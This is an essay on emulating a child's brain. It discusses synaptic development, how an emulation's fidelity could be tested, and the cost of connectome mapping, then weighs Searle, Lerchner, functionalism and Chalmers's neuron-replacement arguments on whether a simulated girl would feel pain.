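An emulation of an adult could stay reasonably faithful for a while even with poor rules for how the brain changes, because the total number of connections is fairly steady in an adult's brain but not in a child's.

Huttenlocher (1979), in *Synaptic density in human frontal cortex*, counted synapses in one area of the frontal lobe in 21 people who had died at ages from birth to 90. The newborns had about as many synapses per cubic millimetre as adults, though the synapses looked immature. The density peaked at one to two years old, about 50% above the adult average. It then fell until about age 16 and stayed roughly level into old age.

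Petanjek, Judaš and colleagues (2011), in *Extraordinary neoteny of synaptic spines in the human prefrontal cortex*, counted spines, the tiny bumps on neurons where most excitatory synapses sit. Spines were two to three times as dense in children as in adults. Their density began to fall at puberty and kept falling through the twenties. The two studies put the start of the decline at different ages, perhaps because they counted different things. Both indicate that a girl of eight has many more connections in her frontal lobe than she will have as an adult.

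Which connections a child keeps depends partly on what she goes on to do, and the scan does not show which ones she was about to lose. If the engineers leave the wiring fixed, the emulated girl keeps all of them, and her frontal lobe remains that of an eight-year-old for as long as the computer runs. (Whether someone who could never grow up would still count as a child is a separate question.) If they let the wiring change, they need the right rules for a child, because a small error would build up. If the model removed 5% too many synapses in each emulated year, nobody would notice at first, but after ten years she would have 40% fewer synapses than she should.

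Linssen and Koene similarly worry that running any emulation for a long time at too low a fidelity could damage it. The damage could be worse for a child, because most of her development is still ahead of her. She would also need an emulated puberty, with hormones that arrive at about the right time and act on the brain in the right way.

Research on animals offers limited help. Zanichelli and colleagues list connectomes of the roundworm at five stages of development, but they found no substantial data on how synapses change in zebrafish. They consider the stability of adult fruit fly brains an advantage. Young zebrafish are harder to work with because their brains can change substantially within days or even hours. In every species they cover, the longest recordings of brain activity last no more than about a hundredth of a lifetime, so there is little evidence of how the same neurons behave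 as an animal grows up.

### Tests for an eight-year-old and a newborn

Linssen and Koene propose checking an emulation with two sets of tests. One set measures network activity, such as how often neurons fire, how regular the gaps between spikes are, how closely groups of cells synchronise, and how complex the response to a stimulus is. The child's age doesn't prevent these measurements, because the engineers can read all of this activity from the running program. They can also check for some faults without a living brain for comparison. For example, neurons can fire in artificial unison if the simulation's time steps are too long, so the engineers can shorten the steps and see whether the unison goes away.

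For most of the other measures, the laboratory would need to know what is normal for this girl, or at least for a child of eight. Zanichelli and colleagues report that surgeons have recorded up to about 100 neurons at a time in patients during operations, typically for 10 to 20 minutes. From such recordings, the laboratory could tell roughly whether the emulated girl's neurons behaved like human neurons, but not whether they behaved like this girl's.

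The second set consists of ordinary psychological tests, and most of those Linssen and Koene name would suit an eight-year-old. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, she would have to work out an unstated rule for sorting cards and notice when it changes. The Tower of London tests planning. The Benton Visual Retention Test, in which people reproduce a figure from memory, is suitable from about age eight. Her parents could fill in the Behavior Rating Inventory of Executive Function, a questionnaire on traits such as self-control and organisation, and compare the answers with what they remember of her.

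Some of the other measures suit a child less well. In the Stroop test, people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Adults find this hard because they cannot help reading the word, but an eight-year-old who reads slowly may have no trouble ignoring it. The questionnaires on mystical experience can probably be left until later.

Linssen and Koene also suggest personal tests, such as asking for specific memories. These tests would mean the most to the parents, but parents are the wrong people to give them because their questions can give away the answers. For example, a mother who asks "Do you remember the crab?" has already revealed that there was a crab. It would be better for a stranger to ask open questions and to score the answers against facts that the family wrote down beforehand and never discussed in the virtual house.

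All of this assumes that somebody tested the girl while she was alive. In the standard case there was time, since her parents agreed to the procedure in advance, but a dying child on strong medication won't score as she did when she was well. Her school records might be a better guide. Linssen and Koene recommend giving the first tests straight after the upload, because they expect the upload itself to change people. With a child, another reason to hurry is that her scores ought to start rising anyway.

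That rise needs its own test, which is the most important one for a child. An emulation with fixed synapses might pass every test given on the first day. It could talk, remember the holiday and perhaps hold a phone number in mind for a few seconds, because ongoing activity can hold the number without any lasting change in the wiring. So the laboratory should tell the emulated girl a story and ask her about it the next morning, teach her a new card game, and check a year later whether her reading has improved. By then there is no original to compare her with, only other children, whose progress varies widely. A good result would show that she was developing as children do, but not whether the original girl would have developed the same way.

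A newborn could take none of the psychological tests on the list. That leaves mostly reflexes, sleep, crying, and the way a baby loses interest in a repeated sound, and healthy newborns are so alike in these that a generic emulation could pass. However, DeCasper and Fifer (1980), in *Of Human Bonding*, let newborns control which voice they heard by how they sucked on a dummy, and the babies learned to suck in the way that produced their own mother's voice. If an emulated newborn preferred a stranger's voice, that would suggest the reconstruction was inaccurate. To check anything more individual, the laboratory would have to examine the network itself or wait for the baby to grow. Waiting would again depend on getting the rules for growth right.

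Nobody has settled what score an emulation would need to pass. Linssen and Koene expect providers to offer emulations of different quality at different prices, and they worry that people with less money would have to live with impairments. An adult can at least weigh that choice beforehand, but parents would be choosing for a child, who might have to live with a poorly emulated frontal lobe because it was cheaper.

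### How far away a human brain is

Researchers have mapped a cubic millimetre of human cortex, about 0.00007% of a brain. Mapping it produced 1.4 petabytes of data, and expert reviewers needed more than three and a half hours to correct each neuron. At that rate, checking all 86 billion neurons would take one person about 150 million working years. Software will greatly reduce that time, as it already has for smaller brains. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from $16,500 in the original roundworm project to around $100 in recent work on zebrafish. Even at $100 per neuron, reconstructing a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are bigger and harder to trace than those of a young fish.

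Imaging a whole human brain within ten years at current speeds would take about 30,000 electron microscopes working in parallel. An Asian-Pacific collaboration plans to image one much faster with X-rays, but at a resolution too coarse to show individual synapses.

Researchers are closer to running a model the size of a human brain than to copying a particular person's wiring. One Chinese team simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on a cluster of about 14,000 graphics processors, running 65 to 119 times slower than real time. At the faster end, a three-hour visit from the parents would take about eight days to simulate. The team estimated the connections from brain scans of living people, which show bundles of fibres but not synapses, so the model did not reproduce any individual's wiring.

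In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain still described modelling the human brain as "out of reach". Their next steps are a fully checked map of a young zebrafish's brain and part of a mouse's. According to The Decoder, Eon Systems plans to emulate a whole mouse brain within two years. That plan looks very optimistic, because a mouse has about 70 million neurons and the largest piece of mouse brain in Zanichelli and colleagues' survey was 0.2% of the whole.

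More money and better machines could eventually produce a complete map of a human brain, because preserved tissue lasts and the mapping can be done slowly. But Zanichelli and colleagues think it may never be possible to record the activity of every neuron in a living human brain. They propose recording and mapping the same small animals, learning how a neuron's structure predicts its behaviour, and then applying what they have learned to bigger brains. Januszewski and Jain's team has released a preliminary dataset with both the activity and the wiring of a single young zebrafish. Engineers working on the girl's brain would depend on rules first learned from animals like that one, and they would have no recording of her own neurons to check those rules against.

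## Whether running the reconstruction produces a mind or only describes one

Even if the laboratory overcomes these problems and the running model passes every test of fidelity to the girl's brain, her parents will still need to know whether running it produces a mind or only describes one. A good weather model matches a storm closely without producing any rain.

### Searle's argument

The best-known argument that running the reconstruction would only describe a mind comes from John Searle. His paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) argues against "strong AI", the claim that a computer with the right program literally has a mind. His example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program could answer no, although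 the story doesn't say whether he did.

Searle imagines himself locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a rule book in English. He follows the rules to match incoming Chinese symbols, by shape alone, with symbols to hand back. The people outside think of the incoming symbols as stories and questions, and of his replies as answers. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese, and a computer running the same program would have nothing that he lacks.

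The argument has five steps:

1. A program consists of formal rules, which pick out symbols by their shape and not by their meaning.
2. A person could follow any such rules without understanding what the symbols mean.
3. Running a program is therefore never enough, by itself, to produce understanding.
4. Brains do produce understanding, and they do it through their physical causes and effects.
5. An artificial mind would therefore need causal powers equal to a brain's, which a program alone cannot supply.

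Searle thought that things other than human brains could have minds. Martians might have them with a different chemistry, and so might a machine built with the right powers. He compared this to asking whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll, which is a question for experiment. The 1980 paper is about intentionality, the feature of a mental state that makes it about something, as the girl's memory is about a beach. In *Consciousness & the Philosophers*, Searle (1997) argues similarly about consciousness and pain.

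Many critics answered that the man is only one part of the room. No single neuron in the girl's head understood English either, and perhaps the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. He accused his critics of insisting without argument that the system must understand. He was right that they had not shown this, but he claimed to have proved that it doesn't. His proof depends on the doubtful assumption that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, nothing there does. If a man could hold a Chinese speaker's whole program in his head, his head might contain an understanding that he had no access to.

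Another reply imagines something very like whole-brain emulation, a program that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain instead of using rules about restaurants. Searle responded by replacing the computer with water pipes. A man follows a program to open and close valves, each connection corresponds to one synapse, and after the right firings the Chinese answers come out at the far end. Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understood Chinese, and absurd to suggest that the two together did. He said such a system is "simulating the wrong things about the brain", because it copies the formal pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to cause mental states.

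It is hard to know how much to trust this reaction. If the system had a valve for each of the brain's 100 trillion or more connections, a man turning one valve a second would need over three million years to turn them all once. Nobody has reliable intuitions about a system like that. The philosopher David Chalmers has pointed out that a brain also looks unlikely to produce a mind. Searle answers that how it looks doesn't matter, because we know that brains cause consciousness. We don't know whether water pipes can cause it too.

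Searle thought that giving the system a body would make no difference. If some of the symbols entering the room came from a robot's camera, and some of those leaving it moved the robot's legs, the man inside would still be matching shapes. On this view the emulated girl's virtual body only supplies her brain model with more symbols. Searle did accept that if a robot with a computer modelled on a human brain behaved just like a person, it would be rational, even irresistible, to believe that it had a mind, until we learned that a formal program explained everything it did. The parents already know how the emulated girl works, so he would presumably have said that her behaviour gives them no such reason to believe she has a mind.

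### Storms, calculators and kittens

Searle also argued that we have no more reason to expect a simulated mind to understand anything than to expect a simulated fire to burn down the neighbourhood or a simulated rainstorm to leave anyone drenched. *From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) quotes this remark as marking a real difference between describing a thing and being one.

Searle contrasts simulation with duplication. He counts any computed copy of a thing's formal pattern as a simulation, so even a perfect emulation of the girl's brain would be a simulation. A duplicate would also have the brain's causal powers.

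David Reichert (2026), in *Simulated rainstorms don't make for an argument*, distinguishes two readings of the storm comparison. The first is that simulated consciousness isn't consciousness. This is true by definition if "simulated" means fake, but functionalists have never claimed that fake consciousness is real. The second is that a simulated brain isn't a brain and therefore isn't conscious. The premise is correct, since a computer has none of a brain's proteins and fats, and a program that models a molecule's mass doesn't acquire that mass. But the conclusion follows only if consciousness depends on a property the computer lacks, and the two sides disagree about whether it does.

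The main reply to Searle is that computing some things does reproduce them. A computer that works out a sum has added the numbers, and a chess program that checkmates its opponent has won the game. When the emulated girl beats her father at cards, he has lost a real game, even if she felt nothing on winning. The blog Conscious Entities gives the example of a letter written on a computer and sent by email, which is a real letter although it never exists on paper. A computer model of rain or digestion is missing something essential, because rain has to be made of water and digestion has to break down food, but a letter or a sum is a pattern that many different materials can carry.

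Chalmers makes the same division in *The Virtual and the Real* (2017), which separates two meanings of "virtual". In the older sense, a virtual tie in an opinion poll is not quite a tie, although it works like one. In the newer sense, a virtual thing is a computer-based version of that thing, and may or may not be a real one, depending on the case. A virtual kitten is plausibly not a kitten, he says, but a virtual library is a library, presumably because people can find and read the books in it.

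A kitten is a young animal of a particular species, which may be reason enough to deny that anything on a computer is a kitten. That would not settle whether an emulated kitten could feel hungry. Similarly, someone could deny that the emulated girl is a human child in the biological sense and still think she has a mind.

The storm example can't settle whether the emulated child has a mind until we know whether minds are more like storms or like sums. The same is true of an example Reichert takes from his colleague Shamil Chandaria, in which a computer simulates every component of a pocket calculator. The simulated calculator contains no plastic or wires, but it gives the right answers, so in the sense that matters to its user it is still a calculator. That doesn't show that a simulated brain feels anything, because feeling might depend on a physical property that the simulation lacks, as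 the simulated calculator lacks plastic.

Some of Searle's supporters would deny that computers even do arithmetic. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, on the "weak AI" view that Searle contrasts with strong AI, a computer's calculation is only "as-if" calculation. The machine changes voltages, and people read them as numbers. For most purposes this distinction hardly matters, since the answer is correct either way, but it matters a great deal for pain, because nobody suffers if the pain is only "as-if".

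A related difficulty is that computer versions of things copy only some of their features. Juul (2019), in *Virtual Reality*, makes this objection to Chalmers. Engineers know which feature of a calculator a copy has to keep, but they don't know which features of a brain consciousness depends on. They could therefore reproduce everything the girl did and still leave out whatever made her conscious.

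The storm comparison is also misleading in another way. It invites us to stand beside the computer and notice that we are dry. But nobody standing beside a biological child feels her grazed knee, so the fact that nothing reaches the bystanders is not evidence that nothing hurts. (Whether virtual rain makes a virtual garden wet is a question about the reality of the garden.)

Some mental activity may be calculation and some may not. Keeping track of which cards have been played looks a lot like calculation, while being in pain may be quite different. Searle reports that Chalmers makes a similar distinction, holding that a description of the brain's functions can explain cognition but not consciousness. Chalmers nevertheless believes that the right organisation always brings consciousness with it, and his main argument is a thought experiment about replacing neurons one by one. On his view,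 an accurate emulation of the girl would feel pain, even though pain is not a kind of calculation. The philosopher Ned Block had objected that, if functionalism were true, the whole population of China could form a conscious mind, with each citizen playing the part of one neuron, and Chalmers accepts this consequence.

### What it takes to run a program

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle also challenged an assumption both sides have shared so far, that the computer really is running the girl's brain model. He wrote that the wall behind him contained so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements would match the steps of the word processor WordStar. The wall could therefore count as running WordStar, and a big enough wall could count as running any program. He had hinted at this in 1980, remarking that nothing stops people from treating the input and output of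 his stomach as information. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical system carries out every simple computation, if we can choose freely how to label its states.

If almost any object can be read as running any program, the bedroom wall in the parents' real house is running the emulated girl too. Then either the wall is conscious or running the program isn't what makes a mind. According to Conscious Entities, Mark Bishop, first author on *From Maps to Metabolism*, had earlier argued that if the right series of states is enough for consciousness, and we can read any series into almost anything, then minds are everywhere, like pixies dancing in every object. Bishop thinks that is ridiculous and concludes that computation cannot be enough for consciousness.

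The answer depends on what it means for a physical system to implement a computation. At a minimum, there has to be a mapping *m* from physical states to the states of the computation. If the system goes from physical state *p* to *p*′ while the computation goes from *A* to *A*′, then

*m*(*p*) = *A* and *m*(*p*′) = *A*′.

A doll with a button and two states, quiet and crying, shows why this isn't enough. Pressing the button switches the doll to the other state, and otherwise it stays as it is.

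| State now | Button | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Pressed | Crying |
| Quiet | Not pressed | Quiet |
| Crying | Pressed | Quiet |
| Crying | Not pressed | Crying |

A child presses the button in the first, second and fourth seconds, but not in the third. The doll starts quiet, then goes to crying, quiet, quiet and crying. The molecules in the wall behind the child also have some arrangement at each of those five moments, and we can call these arrangements *w*0, *w*1, *w*2, *w*3 and *w*4. If we decide that *w*0, *w*2 and *w*3 count as "quiet" and that *w*1 and *w*4 count as "crying", the wall has gone through the same sequence of states as the doll.

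In the 1990s Chalmers argued that a genuine implementation must also get right what *would* have happened. If the child had not pressed the button in the first second, the doll would have stayed quiet. The wall has no connection to the button, so it would still have gone to *w*1, which we have labelled "crying", and that breaks the second rule in the table. We could relabel *w*1 to fit the new history, but a mapping has to be fixed beforehand and satisfy all four rules. The fourth rule never applied in the wall's actual history, because the doll was never left crying without a press.

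Chalmers found that this condition is still too easy to meet. A tape that only records each press obeys all four rules, even in cases that never arise, if we label it "crying" when the number of presses is odd and "quiet" otherwise. With clever enough labelling, a record of inputs could also count as running programs far more complicated than the doll's, including the emulation of the girl.

He therefore also required that a separate part of the machine correspond to each component of a complex computation's state, and that these parts affect one another as the rules require. For the emulated girl, this means that each modelled neuron needs its own place in the computer's memory, and that changing the value stored there must then change the right values elsewhere. Neither a wall nor a tape of everything she had ever seen and heard would have parts that corresponded to her neurons. Even if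 each of 86 billion neurons could only be on or off, the model would have 2 to the power of 86 billion possible states, and the mapping would have to give the right result from any of them.

Researchers can test this directly by altering one stored value and observing the effects. The test is much like using artificial injuries to distinguish an emulation from a script. A properly built emulation should pass.

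Bishop answered the point about what would have happened with an example of two robots that run the same program, except that an engineer has deleted from one of them all the code it won't need on this particular run. Both robots go through the same steps, so it seems odd that unused code should make one conscious and the other not. Conscious Entities grants that this is odd but points out that Bishop's original argument needed the right series of states to turn up by chance in all sorts of objects. That is no longer plausible once the states also have to cause one another, with branches between them.

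Suppose the laboratory records every state of the emulated girl's brain as she falls over one evening, and later plays the recording back. The same states appear in the same order, but each comes from the file and none causes the next. By Chalmers's conditions, the playback doesn't implement her brain model, so a functionalist who accepts them has no reason to think that it hurts anyone a second time. Running the model again from the same starting point would give the functionalist a reason to think so, because the states would again cause one another. Bishop's trimmed robot is a harder case because each of its states does cause the next, but it could no longer respond properly if anything else happened.

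None of this answers Searle's Chinese room argument. In his system of water pipes, each connection corresponds to a synapse, and he still denied that the system understood anything. Chalmers's conditions show that there can be a fact about whether a computer is running the girl's brain model, but not that running it is enough to produce a mind.

### Lerchner's mapmaker

In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Lerchner (2026) makes a new version of the objection about interpretation. He argues that computation is a description of physical events and is never itself a physical process. Lerchner works at Google DeepMind but states that the paper doesn't reflect the company's views (PPC Land, *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious*, 2026).

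Voltages in a chip vary continuously. Lerchner accepts that a transistor may settle by itself at around 5 volts, and that this is a fact about the transistor. But he argues that treating every voltage in that region as the symbol "1" takes a mapmaker, his term for a conscious being who already has concepts and assigns symbols to them. He imagines a device that steps through a series of voltages. Depending on the key used to decode it, the series is a melody, the same melody backwards, or a list of share prices, and nothing in the voltages favours one reading over the others.

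In his account, physics gives rise to consciousness, conscious beings form concepts, and only then can there be any computation. He concludes that most people have the order wrong, because they think physics gives rise to computation, which gives rise to consciousness. On this view, a computation cannot produce the mind it depends on, however complicated it gets. Similarly, he notes, a graphics processor can simulate photosynthesis perfectly without producing one molecule of glucose. He argues that a robot body wouldn't help, because its sensors would only turn the world into more symbols.

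Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, accept that nothing about a voltage makes it a "1", and that a theory on which consciousness depends on such labels would fail. But they think Lerchner conflates interpreting a computation with implementing it. People choose what to call the high voltage in a transistor, but what they call it doesn't make the gate switch. The melody example also covers only a single run, like the example of the wall and its five moments. A real computing mechanism has a range of possible runs, and which one occurs depends on how its parts affect one another.

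Bishop and Nasuto reply on Lerchner's behalf that tying computation to real mechanisms narrows the choice of descriptions but doesn't remove it. Someone still has to decide where the system begins and ends, and which physical differences count as different states. Ma and Kanai agree that every science involves decisions like these. A physiologist can describe a heart as a pump or a gland, but the heart was pumping blood and releasing hormones before anyone described it.

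Ma and Kanai have the stronger argument here. The laboratory's engineers chose which place in memory would represent each of the girl's neurons, but once the model is running, a change to one value alters others, whatever anybody calls them. This supports functionalism less than it might seem to, because Ma and Kanai present their requirements as necessary for a computational account of consciousness and explicitly deny that meeting them is sufficient.

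Lerchner's second argument is about causes. A logic gate in a simulation switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, not because something hurts, and it would switch in the same way if the symbols stood for nothing. The meaning of the symbols therefore has no causal effect, so a pain that existed only in their meaning could not make anyone cry.

But much the same is true of a neuron. It fires because its voltage crosses a threshold, and a physiologist could describe that without mentioning pain. Lerchner answers that pain in a living brain is itself a physical state, so it has physical effects. But a functionalist can say that pain in the emulated girl is also a physical state, a pattern of activity in the computer. To rule that out, Lerchner would need to show that pain depends on what a brain is made of, which is the point in dispute. *Computation enables action*, a 2026 reply to Lerchner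 on the forum LessWrong, quotes Alex Bogdan's similar complaint that Lerchner, by assuming that only a conscious being can have a concept, "risks deciding the issue by definition".

Like Searle, Lerchner allows that an artificial system could be conscious, but only because of its physical make-up, not because of any program it ran.

### When the emulated girl falls

The emulated girl runs across the virtual garden, trips on the step and grazes her knee. She cries and calls for her mother, who is visiting through a headset.

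Everyone can agree that the body and environment simulators turn the fall into the signals that nerves in a real knee would send, and that the brain model responds with the motor signals that produce the tears and the shout.

Searle describes hitting his thumb with a hammer. The blow sets off events in his nervous system that cause an unpleasant feeling, and the feeling makes him yell "Ouch!" He would say that the emulated girl falls and yells without having the feeling that connects the two. On his view, the computer has only calculated what a child in pain would do, and the words "it hurts" that her mother hears are no more a report of pain than the same words from a voice synthesiser.

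Bishop and Nasuto would add that pain matters to an animal because the animal has to keep itself alive. A program has no such stake in what happens to it, and the graze on the virtual knee can't become infected unless an engineer programs the infection. Engineers could also emulate healing and infection, but Bishop and Nasuto would regard that as more description.

Functionalists define pain by its causes and effects, so they don't treat the feeling as a separate event between the fall and the yell. Reichert quotes the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who defines pain as the kind of state that tends to be caused by stress to the body's tissues and tends to cause such things as avoidance, anger and calls to the doctor. The emulated girl has no tissue to damage, but her state occurs in a copy of the circuits that registered damage in the original girl, and it has the usual effects. She holds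 her knee, is furious with the step, wants a plaster and walks round that part of the garden the next day. On this view, she is in pain if her state causes all of this and is connected in the right way to her memories and wishes. The script that plays a clip of crying when a face leaves the screen has no such state, so a functionalist can deny that it suffers.

Searle thinks this definition leaves out what is bad about pain, which is how it feels. Chalmers agrees that the feeling is more than the pattern of causes and effects. But he would expect the emulated girl to have the feeling, because he thinks it comes with the pattern.

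The parents can't find out who is right by watching the emulated child or asking her, because all sides expect her to cry and say the same things. If the original child would have said "it hurts," an accurate model of her brain will say so too, and will probably protest if anyone doubts it.

A lack of tears would be no more informative. Searle mentions patients with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease, who were so completely paralysed that doctors thought they were unconscious when they were awake and terrified. If the laboratory blocked the emulated girl's signals for crying to make visits easier for her parents, the rest of the brain model would stay the same, and so would any pain she had been feeling.

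## The argument from replacing neurons one by one

The parents of the emulated girl can't tell whether she feels anything by watching her cry, but they could think about a brain that is part living tissue and part machine. If a living child feels pain and a computer copy of her brain feels none, the pain must disappear somehow in the cases between them. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, argues that every account of how this happens is hard to believe, so the copy very probably feels pain too. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the sting of a graze or the look of red.

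### Same organisation, same experience

Chalmers defends a principle he calls organisational invariance. A system's functional organisation is the pattern in which its parts affect one another. A description of it would list the parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which each part's next state depends on the current states of the others and on outside input, but not what the parts are made of.

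If *O*(*a*) is the organisation of a conscious system *a*, and *E*(*a*) is its experience, then for any other system *b*,

if *O*(*a*) = *O*(*b*), then *E*(*a*) = *E*(*b*).

The match has to be detailed enough to determine how the system would behave in any situation. Chalmers thinks matching neuron by neuron is probably enough. The two systems also have to be in corresponding states, since a sleeping girl doesn't share the experiences of a twin who is awake. The principle wouldn't apply to an emulation that had lost too many synapses, though it might still be conscious in its own way.

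Chalmers presents this principle as a law of nature, not of logic. A silicon copy of the girl that feels nothing is logically possible, as is a world without relativity, but he claims that the laws of the actual world rule such a copy out. He leaves open whether pain is just a pattern of organisation or something further that always accompanies that pattern. He doesn't claim to have proved the principle, only to have shown that rejecting it has consequences that are harder to accept than people expect.

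### A girl with half a silicon brain

In this version of the standard case, the girl is alive and well, apart from a freshly grazed knee. She is playing cards with her father while surgeons replace one of her neurons with a silicon chip. Tiny converters in the chip pick up the electrical and chemical signals that the neuron would have received, and the chip sends out whatever the neuron would have sent. The surgeons then replace a neighboring neuron. The two chips can exchange digital signals directly, so they no longer need converters between them. As the patch of silicon grows, its chips use chemical signals only at the edge, where they meet the remaining neurons. Eventually the whole brain is silicon.

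Each new part does the old part's job, so the girl behaves throughout as she would have without the replacements. She says that her knee really hurts and that the hearts on her cards are bright red. Chalmers assumes, for the sake of argument, that the all-silicon brain feels nothing. If so, her pain must either vanish suddenly at some point or fade gradually.

| Neurons replaced | What she says | Her pain, if it vanishes suddenly | Her pain, if it fades | Her pain, if organisation settles it |
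|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | "It really hurts" | Sharp sting | Sharp sting | Sharp sting |
| 50% | "It really hurts" | Sharp sting or nothing, depending on the cut-off | Faint itch | Sharp sting |
| 100% | "It really hurts" | Nothing | Nothing | Sharp sting |

If the pain vanishes suddenly, replacing a single neuron is enough to end it. The surgeons could swap that neuron and its chip back and forth, and her whole experience would switch on and off while she kept complaining about her knee. They could probably narrow the change down to a few molecules. Chalmers points out that no known fundamental law of nature contains such a jump, and that any particular place for it would be arbitrary.

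Fading avoids the jump but leads to a strange result at 50% replacement. The girl has a faint itch and sees washed-out pink, yet she insists that she feels a sharp sting and sees bright red. If beliefs depend on how the brain works, she sincerely believes this. She is awake, attentive and thinking clearly, yet wrong about nearly everything she feels. An ordinary child's experience also fades as she falls asleep, but so does her ability to report it. Chalmers thinks that rational people who are paying attention can generally tell what their experiences are like. He concludes that the pain most likely doesn't fade, and so is still there at 100%.

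Chalmers allows that small changes might add up to a loss of consciousness, but he finds it incredible that the girl partway through the replacement could have faded experience without noticing. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026), a critical paper, instead presents the argument as a slippery slope: a single chip makes no difference, so the next makes none either, and so on until every neuron is replaced. The paper is right that many people hear the argument this way, but this version fails because the same reasoning would prove that a heap of sand is still a heap when one grain is left.

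### Red, blue, red

The argument so far leaves open the possibility that the all-silicon girl is conscious but has different experiences, such as seeing blue where she used to see red. Chalmers's second thought experiment addresses this possibility by dividing the replacement into ten equal stages. Red and blue differ so much that at least one stage would have to change the colour noticeably. The surgeons build a silicon version of that tenth of her brain, install it beside the living tissue that does the same job, and add a switch that selects which of the two is in use.

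When they flip the switch, the hearts on her cards look blue to the girl instead of red, and when they flip it again, the hearts look red. She is staring straight at them but notices nothing and plays her next card as usual, because her organisation is the same in both positions of the switch. A similar switch could turn a sharp pain into a faint one and back. Chalmers adds that if experience could change like this, it might be changing in everyone all the time, because the molecules in a living brain are always being rearranged while the neurons go on doing the same work.

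In 1995 Chalmers thought the dancing qualia argument was more powerful than the fading qualia argument. He now prefers the fading qualia argument, according to Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*. There is a good reason to find the dancing qualia argument less convincing. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, argues that if the front of the brain gets exactly the same signals from the back, it isn't absurd that introspection should miss a real change in experience. Chalmers can grant that this is possible and still think it unlikely, but that is a weaker objection than calling it absurd.

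### Whether she could be that wrong

Searle imagined a patient who realises with horror that he is going blind as silicon replaces his brain. He wants to cry out, but he hears his own voice calmly telling the doctors that he sees a red object. By analogy, the half-silicon girl would know that her pain was fading but be unable to say so, and her voice would go on complaining of pain.

Chalmers replies that nothing in her brain could correspond to the horror. Her remaining neurons are firing exactly as they would during an ordinary card game, and the chips are doing what the lost neurons would have done. Her thoughts would have to change from "my turn" to "I'm trapped" without any change in what the parts of her brain were doing. This is hard to reconcile with Searle's own view that brain processes cause thoughts.

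Searle also complained that the argument begs the question, since it never shows that a system with the right organisation and no consciousness is impossible. As stated, this objection fails, because Chalmers starts by assuming that such a system exists and then asks about the intermediate cases. Mogensen reports a stronger version from Ned Block. Chalmers says that nothing is wrong with the half-silicon girl because her organisation is intact. But if experience depends on biology, her ability to judge her own experience has broken down completely. Calling her healthy because her organisation is intact therefore assumes that only organisation matters.

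Some people are this wrong about themselves, such as patients with Anton syndrome, who are blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers answers that their reasoning is impaired and the girl's isn't, which brings back Block's question of what counts as impairment. But Block's supporters have to accept the odd conclusion that a change of material would have destroyed the girl's knowledge of her own pain while leaving all her other abilities intact.

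Mogensen's own answer avoids even that. It uses the analogy of a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers replace it with gold, one speck at a time. At some stage there is no definite answer to whether a bronze stands on the pedestal, but there is never a bronze of somebody else. If consciousness is essentially a pattern of *brain* activity, the same could be true of the girl. At 50% replacement, there would be no definite answer to whether she had a sharp sting, but it would be definitely false that she had a faint itch instead, so there would be no point at which a conscious child was mistaken about a faded pain.

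This works only if her experience must be either wholly present or wholly absent. Otherwise the surgeons could replace only the neurons that handle vision. The rest of her brain would still produce experiences of touch and sound, and she would be blind without noticing, which is the kind of error Mogensen wants to avoid. He therefore relies on holism, the view that the parts of an experience are conscious only as parts of the whole. Chalmers also accepts holism, with some caveats. One reason to reject it is a theory that local activity at the back of the brain is enough for seeing. But that theory also allows for experiences that people cannot report, which would weaken Chalmers's argument anyway.

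A drawback of allowing borderline cases of consciousness is that a girl sobbing over her knee might be one, and then there would be no fact about whether it hurts. Many philosophers, including Chalmers and Searle, think consciousness can't have borderline cases. Mogensen replies that humans evolved by tiny steps from single cells, so without borderline cases there would also have to be a sharp boundary somewhere in that history, unless everything is conscious or nothing is.

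Sudden loss has its defenders as well. In a proposal by Sebastián and Martínez that Mogensen discusses, the vividness of experience, *H*, changes at the rate

d*H*/d*t* = *LH* + *H*³ − *H*⁵,

where *L* goes down as neurons drop out. Vividness settles where this rate is zero. When *L* is 0, it can settle at 1. As *L* falls to −0.25, that level drops only to about 0.71, and below −0.25 the only level left is zero. One more neuron could then tip the girl from a fairly vivid pain into nothing. Mogensen objects that they give no reason to think vividness obeys this equation. Besides, *H* passes through every value on the way down, so she would still have a faint pain for a while and be wrong about it.

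He prefers to compare experience to handwriting. Someone writes a sentence about bright yellow socks over and over, pressing more lightly each time. The writing gets fainter until it disappears, but the socks it describes stay bright yellow. The girl's pain might similarly keep its full strength until whatever carries it fails.

These replies show that someone who thinks consciousness is biological can reject Chalmers's conclusion without contradiction and, on Mogensen's version, without implying that the girl is absurdly deluded. But they give no independent reason to believe that biology matters, so for anyone who starts undecided, the argument is still a good reason to lean towards thinking that the silicon girl feels her knee.

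### The nation with a grazed knee

Block's China brain, in which citizens linked by radio play the part of neurons, suggests the opposite conclusion. To match the girl's 86 billion neurons, each of about 1.4 billion people would have to play about 60. Most people who hear this find it incredible that the nation as a whole could have a sore knee, in addition to whatever its citizens felt.

Chalmers thinks the replacement argument applies unchanged to a system made of people, and he finds it no stranger for such a system to have a mind than for a brain to have one. Surgeons could replace the girl's neurons with tiny people instead of chips, or with people of normal size linked to her body by radio. With half her neurons replaced, she would again be either right about her pain or bizarrely wrong.

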